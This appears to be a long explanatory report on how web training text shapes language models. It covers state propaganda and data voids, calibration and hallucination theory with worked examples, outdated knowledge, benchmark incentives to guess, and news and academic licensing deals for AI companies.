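
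The model often repeated the story without the number. When the researchers put the true figure of 24 into the training text but kept the misleading wording, the models still repeated the claim about the arrests. Robinson's complaint about the Times was similar. A filter that checked only figures would miss such a story.

These experiments show that small amounts of concentrated text can change a model's output. They don't show that models learn whichever view appears on the most web pages. In each case, the researchers gave the model the misleading text late in training or in a small artificial world. A training set of trillions of tokens also contains many competing accounts.

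### Citing a falsehood without believing it

Much of the alarm about propaganda concerns chatbots that search the web, which can cite false pages their models never saw in training. In March 2025 the misinformation tracker NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. In a small study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that manipulation explained such answers. They attribute the answers to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. If no reputable outlet has covered a claim, the search may return only the sites that invented or copied it.

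Data voids extend Robinson's argument. A paywall or crawler block can create one even when a good report exists, because the chatbot can't open the report. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that surface Russian state media, describes earlier evidence that hostile states may target such gaps deliberately. These states would need only to be first on a subject that no one else covers for free, even if the truth outweighed their claims across the web as a whole.

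When a chatbot is given several pages, their sources make some difference to its answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference. A network of 150 sites that republish one another's claims could supply that repetition. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 13 models changed their answers more in response to a source's popularity than to its reliability, though both effects were small.

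Li and colleagues also tested retrieval, using questions about which country 251 disputed territories belong to. Giving four models Wikipedia articles improved their agreement with the reference answers in seven of eight comparisons. Giving them state media lowered it in eight of 16 comparisons and raised it in two. But the test favours Wikipedia because the reference answers came from it, and all four models date from 2024.

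Text is also harder to remove from a model's weights than from search results. A search company can drop a website from its results in a day, and the next answer will no longer cite it. Once text has changed a model's weights, DFRLab describes full retraining as the only fix. That may be too pessimistic, since Tian and Rizoiu restored the correct capitals by training on true statements, though decisions based on those facts did not fully recover.

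### Where one side supplies most of the text

Drift is most plausible in languages with little text online. In FineWeb's multilingual collection, state media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages came from government-controlled outlets. A few free public broadcasters have the same influence in other languages. State media supplied 6.8% of Māori pages and 6.4% of Scottish Gaelic ones, and none of those pages came from government-controlled outlets.

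Commercial models show signs of this influence. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%. A wider test covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. When answering in the local language, models tended to describe the government more favourably in countries where the press was less free.

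The comparison across countries shows only a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may view its government more favorably for reasons other than propaganda. But commercial models were trained on the scripted text. When given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, they completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated this test and reported on his website, solomonmg, that newer models completed substantially more.

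Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets can leave everything open because governments fund them and they don't need subscribers. This advantage has little to do with falsehood. Health authorities can do the same, and a smaller study of official vaccine schedules suggests that their free, consistently worded text influences models too. What a model learns from the open web therefore depends partly on who can afford to publish without charging readers, including propagandists, public broadcasters and vaccination programmes.

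## Calibration: how missing and repeated text affect a model's confidence

Gaps in a model's knowledge do less harm if the model is less confident where the gaps are. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, just as a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. The table compares two invented models that each give 100 answers at each of three confidence levels.

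| Stated confidence | Correct answers, calibrated model | Correct answers, overconfident model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 | 35 |
| 70% | 70 | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 65 |

Calibration is different from accuracy. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A calibrated model can also either answer or decline to answer when it is unsure. If it is 20% confident about the month when work on a bridge will begin, it can name the month or say that it doesn't know. If it always answers in such cases, it will be wrong four times out of five.

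### Why facts seen only once matter

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated model must produce some hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, even if everything in its training text is true. The result applies to base models, which have had only pretraining. It covers arbitrary facts (those that can't be worked out from other facts), such as how a commissioner voted at a particular meeting, but not facts that follow from a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger.

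In Kalai and Vempala's special sense of the word, a model is "calibrated" if the probability that it generates a statement matches how often such statements appear in the kind of text it was trained on. A model can therefore be calibrated to its training text and still be wrong about the world.

Their simplest result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7 ÷ √n

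Here n is the number of training documents, and the once-seen rate is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by n. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. The argument has three steps:

1. Some facts in any new batch of text will be missing from the training text. The Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical tool, predicts how many. If 10% of the mentions in a sample are of facts that appear nowhere else in it, then about 10% of the mentions in further text will be of facts that the sample lacks.
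2. A calibrated model must therefore give about 10% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Otherwise it would underestimate how often new facts turn up.
3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and most are false. Each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates, for example. Nearly all of the 10% therefore goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that many unremarkable facts, such as those in the notes of public meetings, appear only once even in a training set as large as the web. Published papers usually appear in several places, so Kalai and Vempala's result gives no statistical reason for models to invent references. They suggest that invented references may instead result from models' limited capacity.

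The proof makes the strong assumptions that each document states at most one fact, the training text contains no errors, and the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. The simplest version also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally likely to appear in text. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without that last condition, the remaining bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

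Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that some unseen statements are more plausible than others, at least in science. They add a group of plausible candidates to the theory. If a share γ of the probability a model gives these candidates falls on true ones, the model produces γ ÷ (1 − γ) new truths for every falsehood among them. They then trained an open model to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. When more of the training examples involved combinations of elements that appeared only once, the model produced more correct new formulas and more wrong ones. A model might likewise guess roughly what a two-lane bridge costs, but it would get the exact figure only by luck.

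### The 2025 extension

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the original theory to include questions and models that can decline to answer. It starts with a simpler task, sorting a mixture of true statements and random errors into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from small terms and miscalibration, the model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate when sorting. A model that can't sort correct birthdays from wrong ones will therefore also generate wrong ones.

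For arbitrary facts, this leads back to a bound based on the once-seen rate:

error rate ≥ once-seen rate − 2 ÷ (fewest wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration

N is now the number of training examples, each a question with its response, and the once-seen rate excludes "I don't know" responses. For birthdays, the second term is 2 ÷ 364, or about half a percentage point. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as roughly the once-seen rate, so no one could prove a much higher minimum from these assumptions.

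Pretraining should leave a base model calibrated. If the model gives too much probability, in total, to the statements it rates as likely, scaling all those probabilities down by the same factor would reduce the average penalty that pretraining minimises. Training tends to make adjustments that simple, so the error shouldn't persist. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for preferred answers.

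The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly.

### A county with 1,000 facts

The following example is derived from the theory and uses invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 arbitrary facts about a county appear in news articles on the web. The articles mention 400 of the facts once, 300 twice and 300 ten times, for a total of 4,000 mentions. The once-seen rate is 400 ÷ 4,000, or 10%.

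Kalai and colleagues' formal definition divides by the number of training examples, so a fact with ten mentions adds ten to the denominator. Dividing by the number of facts instead would give 40%, because 400 of the 1,000 facts appear once. Readers could easily make this mistake from the paper's own example, which says that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in pretraining, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The resulting error rate is also a share of what the model generates, in which well-known facts come up more often than obscure ones.

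Now suppose paywalls cut many of the articles to teasers, and each mention has an even chance of being lost. Half of the 400 facts with one mention vanish. Of the 300 facts with two mentions, about 75 keep both, 150 keep one and 75 vanish. Nearly all the facts with ten mentions survive. The last column shows a different change to the original articles, in which 100 of the facts with one mention come from agency reports and forty newspapers print each report.

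| | Full articles | Half the mentions lost to teasers | Full articles with agency copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts never seen | 0 | 275 | 0 |
| Facts seen once | 400 | 353 | 300 |
| Facts seen twice | 300 | 88 | 300 |
| Facts seen three times or more | 300 | 284 | 400 |
| All mentions | 4,000 | 2,000 | 7,900 |
| Once-seen rate | 10% | 18% | 4% |

The teasers reduce the number of facts seen once, because more facts lose their only mention than drop from two mentions to one. But they reduce total mentions by a much larger proportion, so the once-seen rate rises from 10% to 18%. If the theory's other assumptions held, a calibrated base model would have to make up facts almost twice as often when writing about the county.

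The middle column also shows why the Good–Turing estimate works. The 2,000 lost mentions include 200 of facts that had only one mention, 150 of facts that lost both of their two, and about three of facts that lost all ten. That makes 353 mentions of facts the model never saw, or 18% of the lost text, which is exactly the once-seen rate in the text that remained. (The example ignores the inequality's correction terms. They would swamp a sample of 4,000 mentions but are negligible for billions.)

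Real teasers keep an article's opening facts, which other outlets are most likely to repeat, so the mentions they remove aren't random. In an extreme case, paywalls might remove exactly the 400 facts that were mentioned once. The once-seen rate would then fall to zero, although the model would learn 400 fewer facts. The inequality would no longer require any falsehoods, because the theory concerns text like the training text, which would never mention the missing facts, but readers might still ask about them. Teasers can therefore move the bound in either direction, and a low once-seen rate doesn't show that a model's training text covered enough to answer people's questions.

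### When copies look like confirmation

The agency reports in the last column lower the once-seen rate from 10% to 4%, although no additional reporter checked the facts. This is an improvement under the theory, which assumes that training text is always true and that a model learns a fact better when it sees it more often. On the web, however, the agency might have made a mistake.

Suppose a reporter gets the cost of a bridge wrong 10% of the time. If forty newspapers copy her report, the chance that all forty are wrong is still 10%. If two such reporters work independently and give the same figure, the chance that it is wrong is at most 0.01 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1%, even if reporters who err always make the same error. Two independent reports are much better evidence than forty copies of one. But training a model to predict text pushes it to assign high probability to whatever appears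 often, and the text rarely shows which reports were independent.

Deduplication removes many of these copies, which raises the once-seen rate again. This helps if a model's confidence should reflect the number of independent sources. But deduplication leaves rewrites in place, so the forty copies might be reduced to one agency report and a dozen rewrites, all with the same wrong cost.

### What experiments have found

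Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship directly by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began by training many very simple models, which predict each item in a list from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. Each statement listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the once-seen rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' generated statements that were false rose from almost nothing to about 50%.

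Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned (trained further) four small language models on invented biographies. In one experiment, they trained the smallest model, T5-Small, normally for most of the run and then repeated a randomly chosen 5% of the biographies ten times. Its rate of false statements fell by about 40%, but its miscalibration rose. They think the model became overconfident about the repeated biographies, so it generated them more often and made fewer statements about people it had barely learned about.

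The drawback was that, when asked for a particular fact such as a person's birthday, the model made about as many mistakes as it had just before the repetition began. A model trained normally kept improving on this test but continued to generate more falsehoods when it wrote freely. The researchers also warn that a model may become more likely to bring up whatever it has seen repeated.

The 40% figure probably overstates what repetition could do for a chatbot. Most chatbots are built more like GPT-2 than like T5, and in Miao and Kearns's two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training made hallucination worse, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%. All the biographies were also correct by definition. Miao and Kearns conclude that developers should reconsider the policy of removing every duplicate, which is reasonable for text that someone has checked. But their results are a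 poor reason to leave syndicated copies in a web crawl, because the same mechanism would make a model overconfident about an error that forty newspapers had printed.

Uzunoglu and colleagues found a different effect when they repeated the whole training set. They trained an open model with 20 billion parameters on 4,000 chemistry examples for one, three or five passes. After one pass, calibration error on new examples was nearly the same whatever the once-seen rate. After three or five passes, it increased with the once-seen rate, so repetition harmed calibration most when the training set had the most examples of a kind that appeared only once. This may matter for language models because developers often repeat the web pages they rate most highly, though results from a few thousand chemical formulas may not hold for a web crawl.

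Both teams changed how often facts or examples appeared, but neither cut documents short. The claim that teasers affect calibration therefore rests on the derivation above. A direct test would train matched models on full articles and on teasers, then compare each model's confidence with its accuracy. The most worrying result would be that the teaser-trained model was as confident about facts from later in the articles as about facts from the openings.

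### Effective knowledge dates

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training text. Old and repeated pages can make a model's knowledge of a subject more out of date than the cutoff suggests. Suppose a county raised its cost estimate for a bridge from $48 million to $55 million in 2025. If ten pages in the training data give the old figure and three give the new one, a model that matches these frequencies will give $48 million a probability of about 77%, even if its stated cutoff is in 2026.

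*Dated Data* (2024) found two reasons why the open models of its time could be current on one source and years behind on another. Their training sets contained many near copies of the same document, including older versions of Wikipedia articles, which deduplication had missed because of small differences such as citation numbering. Developers had also relied on new Common Crawl releases for recent information, but much of the text in those releases was far older than the release date. *Dated Data* therefore recommends a separate cutoff for each source.

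Those models are now of historical interest, and some developers have changed their methods. For example, Olmo 3's rule keeps the most recently crawled of several near copies, which should help with successive versions of one encyclopedia article. It won't help with the bridge, because the 2024 and 2026 news reports are different articles and both belong in the archive.

Crawler blocks may now push effective dates further back for news, because old crawls still contain the articles a newspaper published before it blocked crawlers, while later crawls lack its newer ones. A model trained on all the crawls could have plenty of text that supports an outdated fact and little that corrects it. This is an inference from the rise in blocking since 2023, and no one appears to have measured the effect.

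### Why some models guess more than others

Missing text leaves a model with questions it can't answer. How it responds depends heavily on how developers train and test it after pretraining. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% confident scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and zero if it declines, so guessing always gives a higher average score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, makes the same complaint and adds that such scoring gives AI companies a reason to have their models attempt every question.

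Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 point, and not answering earns 0. When t is 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 20% confident would then lose 7 points on average by guessing, and one that is 90% confident would break even.

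Artificial Analysis built a factual test that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, which describes the current version, defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the correct answer. It doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't factor in the model's confidence. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

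Models that know more do not tend to guess less. The firm also publishes each model's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which lets us estimate how four models divided their answers. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model and effort | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
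| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than any other model on the test introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), but it guessed on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon answered far fewer correctly but rarely gave a wrong answer. The paper had already found that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its hallucination rate.

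Companies keep their training data secret, so differences in web text could explain part of the gap in guessing rates between one company's models and another's. But a single model's rate also changes with its settings. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 4% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and at high effort it guessed on 11%. Both settings presumably share the same pretraining, so differences in web text can't explain that change.

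The effect of missing text on wrong answers therefore depends on the guessing rate:

share of wrong answers = share not answered correctly × hallucination rate

Suppose paywalls and crawler blocks made a model lose the answers to another 10 questions in every 100. It would give 0.4 more wrong answers at a rate of 4%, and 5.9 more at 59%. This assumes that the model guesses as often on the newly missing facts as on the others. A teaser might make it guess more often, because the model would recognise the bridge, the county and the vote, and lack only the detail being asked about.

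## What licensing deals cover and what they leave out

An AI company can buy permission to use text that it can't crawl or doesn't want to risk being sued for crawling. News reports usually call this an "AI licensing deal", but a deal can grant several separate rights, and only the right to train affects what a model stores in its weights.

### The rights and terms in a licence

Suppose an AI company signs a deal with the county newspaper that reported on the bridge. The contract could grant any of these rights:

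| Right | What the company may do |
| --- | --- |
| Training | Use the report to adjust a model's weights |
| Retrieval | Fetch the report when a user asks about the bridge, and base the answer on it |
| Display | Show the user a summary or an excerpt |
| Archive access | Obtain the newspaper's older articles, for whichever of the other uses the contract allows |

Attribution terms require the company to name the newspaper or link to its site. Exclusive licences, which would stop the newspaper from selling the same rights to the company's competitors, are rare. In Digiday's *News Corp explores multi-LLM licensing playbook*, the licensing lawyer Aaron Rubin explains that both sides expect non-exclusive deals by default, because publishers want several customers and AI companies want several sources.

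The length of a deal matters more for retrieval than for training. When a retrieval licence expires, the company has to stop fetching the articles. A model already trained on them keeps what it learned, unless the contract requires the company to withdraw the model.

Publishers can also sell rights as a group. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) distinguishes a direct licence, usually between one copyright holder and one customer, from a voluntary collective licence, where an organisation negotiates for many holders. Under a statutory licence, the government sets the price and terms, and the customer doesn't need the holder's permission.

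### Two contracts compared

The New York Times has a multi-year deal with Amazon, announced in May 2025. It lets Amazon both train its models on Times content and show summaries and short excerpts of it in products such as its voice assistant Alexa, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year.

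Anthropic's first deal with a news publisher appears to be much narrower. The trade publication Adweek reported on November 4, 2026, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic had signed a deal with the Associated Press (AP) just before the US midterm elections. Anthropic did not respond to Adweek's questions, and AP would not comment on the record. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) summarises Adweek's report.

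| | The New York Times and Amazon | AP and Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Yes | Not reported |
| Use in answers | Summaries and short excerpts, in real time | Election-night data, in real time |
| Archive | Not reported | Not reported |
| Credit to the publisher | Not reported | Yes |
| Price and length | $20 million to $25 million a year, according to a press report; several years | Undisclosed |

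Accounts differ on what data the AP deal covered. Ehsan calls them polling data and notes that Adweek didn't mention results or race calls. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes them as election results in *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026). Both accounts rely on Adweek, so neither confirms the other.

The AP deal shows how a licence can improve a model's answers without changing its weights. When someone asked Claude about the election that night, the system could retrieve AP's latest figures and credit AP in the answer. If the same user had switched off search and asked again, Claude would have had no more information about the election than it did the day before. A later version of Claude may learn the results in training, but it could learn them from the many free pages that report them.

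The right to train, as in Amazon's deal, lets a model store new facts in its weights but doesn't guarantee that it will. If Amazon bought the same right from the county newspaper, its training data would include the engineers' objections to the bridge, but only once, and a model may retain almost nothing of a fact it sees only once. Amazon could repeat or paraphrase the article many times, if the contract allowed it, but is unlikely to do this for every local story. Retrieval needs only one copy, so for facts that a single outlet reported, a retrieval licence is probably more useful to users than a training licence, as long as the system actually searches.

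### What the recent deals say

In October 2026, Google announced that more than 400 publications had joined a programme in which it pays for news content to use in AI features. The programme began as a pilot in 2025. Reuters' *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program* (2026) lists CNN, the Financial Times and Axios among the new members. Google promised clear attribution and direct links to the publishers' sites, but did not disclose what it pays.

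CNN's and Reach's public descriptions of their deals with Google don't make clear whether Google may train on their articles. CNN (2026) announced a multi-year partnership in which it will provide "enhanced content rights". According to Editor and Publisher's *CNN announces AI partnership with Google*, these rights enable experimental features in Google products. Reach, which owns many British and Irish newspapers, used the same phrase for its deal. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* that Reach's announcement doesn't explain how payment works, how long the deal lasts, or which features will use Reach's journalism.

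"Enhanced content rights" could mean retrieval, longer excerpts, training or some combination. Four months earlier, MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) reported that Google wanted broader permissions from publishers, including the right to train models. The new deals may or may not include that right. The same is true of the multi-year licence between Meta and the magazine publisher Condé Nast, which Davies (2026) reported on November 30 in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*.

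Google is also testing a second scheme, the "AI contribution pilot". Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that it pays publishers when their content contributes "significantly" to an answer from Gemini or from the AI features in Google Search. Google decides what counts as significant, and publishers see a monthly sum without an explanation of how Google calculated it. They can leave at any time. Google says the material helps ground its answers and keep them accurate, which suggests it uses the material for retrieval.

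Rob Kelly, who hosts a programme about the media business, has logged 99 deals between AI companies and content owners. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) summarises his findings. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and now training is the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50% of them. Kelly thinks the money is moving towards the right to use content when a model answers a question, though he doesn't expect training deals to disappear.

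His two figures don't measure quite the same thing. A deal can include training without emphasising it, as Amazon's arguably does, so the share of deals that permit training may have fallen less than the figures suggest. The count also depends on what qualifies as an AI deal. Kelly includes a $100 million arrangement between the Times and Google, while Tobitt counts only one AI licensing agreement for the Times, with Amazon. A decline is still plausible, and it means that a growing number of deals may add little to what models can answer without searching.

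### What companies pay

Few companies publish their prices, so most of the known figures come from journalists or people who follow the market.

| Deal | Reported price | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News Corp and OpenAI | $250 million over five years | Kelly's records |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Press report |
| The New York Times and Google | $100 million | Kelly's records |
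| The New York Times and Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | Press report |
| Bennett, Coleman (The Times of India) and OpenAI | About $5 million a year | Press estimate |
| Indian Express Group and OpenAI | About $3 million a year | Press estimate |
| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | About $10 million in the first year, with further payments through 2027 | Software vendor's list |

The Indian figures and the figure for News Corp and Meta are from Tobitt (2026), *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*. The last row is from Media Minute. These prices are hard to compare because the contracts cover different rights and different amounts of text. But if the estimates are roughly right, OpenAI pays the publisher of The Times of India about a tenth of what it pays News Corp.

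Licensing payments can be a much larger share of a big publisher's profit than of its revenue. News Corp had revenue of $2.28 billion and net income of $215 million in the quarter it reported in November 2026. At $50 million a year, the OpenAI deal would bring in $12.5 million a quarter, or about 0.5% of revenue. Kelly argues that licence income is nearly all profit, because the publisher has already paid for the articles. In that case the deal's income before tax would equal almost 6% of News Corp's net income.

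Publishers argue that licensing can pay for reporting that wouldn't otherwise exist. This matters because models can't learn from articles that nobody wrote. But publishers can usually spend the money as they like. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes an argument that fees go to whoever owns the rights and may never reach authors. OpenAI's three-year deal with Axios is a rare example of one tied directly to new reporting. It included money for local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, according to Digiday.

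### The collective licence and its payment rule

An AI company can't negotiate separately with every county newspaper. The Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit controlled by publishers, launched in November 2026 to sell one licence on behalf of many. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a press release in which the collective claims more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. The first customer is Yahoo, for its AI search engine Scout.

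Guaglione (2026) interviewed Doug Leeds, one of the collective's founders, for *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*. Yahoo pays a blanket fee for access to everything in the collective. The fee is a percentage of revenue, and companies with less revenue pay a lower percentage so that new companies can afford to join. Leeds would not disclose what Yahoo pays.

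The collective then divides the money according to how Yahoo used each publisher's content. According to an excerpt from the same article, quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), each publisher's share depends on whether Scout retrieved the content, grounded an answer in it or displayed it, and whether it credited the publisher. A publisher whose article Scout used to check a fact might earn less than one whose election results Scout displayed and credited.

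This rule is easy to justify because a displayed article may replace a visit to the publisher's site, but it could undervalue some important uses. Suppose Scout is about to tell a user that engineers supported the bridge, but drops the claim after finding the county newspaper's report of their objections. The report has prevented an error, but the newspaper isn't named and its share may be small.

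Mather Economics, which analyses publishers' businesses, estimated on the day of the launch that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The projection uses an economic model based on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and no AI company has announced that it will pay that much. Yahoo is the only known buyer, and its licence covers AI search answers.

Other groups let publishers cooperate without selling a joint licence. MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream* reported that Microsoft worked with AP, Condé Nast, USA Today and others on a marketplace where publishers can license content to AI products. SPUR, a coalition founded in February 2026 by the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News, writes common standards and leaves each member to make its own deals. Stanciuc (2026)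 reported in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that it has more than 80 members in over 20 countries.

SPUR's first standard, launched in October, gives AI companies a way to record each time they retrieve an article, use it in an answer, cite it or display it, and to send those records to the publisher. Rijo (2026), in *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*, reported that other publishers' organisations support the standard. The records would make payments easier to check. But all four events happen when a system answers a question, so the records wouldn't show whether a company had trained on the article.

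### Payment per crawl

A website can also state a price that any crawler can read. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), the standard that the Internet Licensing Collective grew out of, adds licence terms to a site's robots.txt file. Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* lists the options as free use, attribution, a subscription, payment per crawl and payment per inference. Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* explains that with payment per inference, an AI company pays only when it uses the content to generate a response.

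These two payment methods can produce very different sums. Suppose the county newspaper charges invented prices of one cent per crawl or a tenth of a cent per answer. A company fetches the bridge report once, stores it and uses it in 500 answers. It owes one cent if it pays per crawl and 50 cents if it pays per answer. If no one asks about the bridge, it still owes one cent under the first method but nothing under the second.

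Payment per answer doesn't suit training well, because once a model has learned from billions of pages, there is no simple way to tell which of them contributed to a particular sentence. Payment per crawl can cover training, but a newspaper is paid only once per crawl, however long the company uses the model.

Like the rest of robots.txt, an RSL notice works only if AI companies honour it, as Digiday pointed out. A server can go further by withholding the page and sending the code 402, "Payment Required", but only if it recognises the visitor as a bot. In the RSL Collective's announcement of version 1.0 (2025), a Cloudflare executive said that requests for its customers' sites receive over a billion of these responses a day. This figure doesn't show how many crawlers paid.

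Charging crawlers for access could make open training data worse. Common Crawl gives its archive away, so it is unlikely to pay. If a server answers its crawler, CCBot, with a 402 ("Payment Required") code, every developer who relies on the archive loses the article. A large company could pay for its own copy, but the makers of an open model such as Olmo 3 probably couldn't do so across the web. Direct licences have the same effect, because OpenAI's contract with News Corp gives it articles that don't become available to anyone else.

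### Academic publishers

Academic publishers have sold text to AI companies since at least May 2024, when, according to Media Minute, Microsoft made a deal with Informa, which owns the journal publisher Taylor & Francis. Wiley, another large academic publisher, has also licensed content for AI.

Smaller publishers can use a collective licence from the Copyright Clearance Center, an American organisation that collects fees for the reuse of published work. The Center's *Addressing Responsible AI with Voluntary Collective Licensing* explains that the licence is for organisations that train models for external use. According to the Center's *AI Systems Training License* (2026), the licence is voluntary and non-exclusive, and it covers content that the licensee already buys or subscribes to. A developer therefore gets permission to train on papers but has to obtain them separately.

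Training on complete papers could teach a model about methods and limitations that abstracts leave out, at least for papers whose findings appear in many places. But it wouldn't let a research agent open a paper when a user needs it. In the Spanish-plume test, the library login helped the agents by giving them access during the search, which a training licence doesn't provide.

### The legal setting

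American courts have not settled whether AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted text. In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted AI companies' defence of fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, though one of them warned that such copying will often be illegal. Three months later, Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for about $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 per work according to Ehsan. On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, when it trained a competing search tool on them. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its ruling doesn't decide whether training generative AI is fair use. The suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023 has not reached trial, and many other publishers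 and authors have cases pending against the company. In one of these cases, the US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI, arguing that training on publishers' work can be fair use. If courts agree, AI companies will have less reason to buy training rights, but they may still pay for text they can't otherwise obtain, such as live data and articles behind server-side paywalls.

### Who gets a deal

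Large publishers made most of the early direct deals. Enders Analysis' *AI, press and licensing* (2024) was subtitled "Deals for the chosen few", and the Reuters Institute still says that individual deals are often arranged by large publishers such as AP, Germany's Axel Springer, Spain's Prisa Media and France's Le Monde. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers have the hardest time because they lack the lawyers that large publishers have and, unlike small publishers, aren't mainly looking to be discovered.

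Schemes that don't require negotiation may help. Google's contribution pilot has appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones. Digiday reported that the News/Media Alliance has arranged a deal for its members with Bria, an AI company that will pay them according to how often their content is used in responses. The Alliance also has a deal with ProRata, but Kelly believes that ProRata hasn't yet paid its publishers. The owners of 400 American local newspapers have instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Tobitt.

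Even the broadest schemes cover a small part of the news. Google's 400 publications would be about 0.4% of the 103,000 domains that Lazzaroni and colleagues found in Common Crawl's news archive, and the Internet Licensing Collective's 3,000 members would be about 3%. These comparisons are rough, because one publication can have several domains, many of the collective's members aren't news outlets, and large outlets publish far more articles than small ones. But if only one small newspaper reported a fact, that newspaper is probably in neither group.

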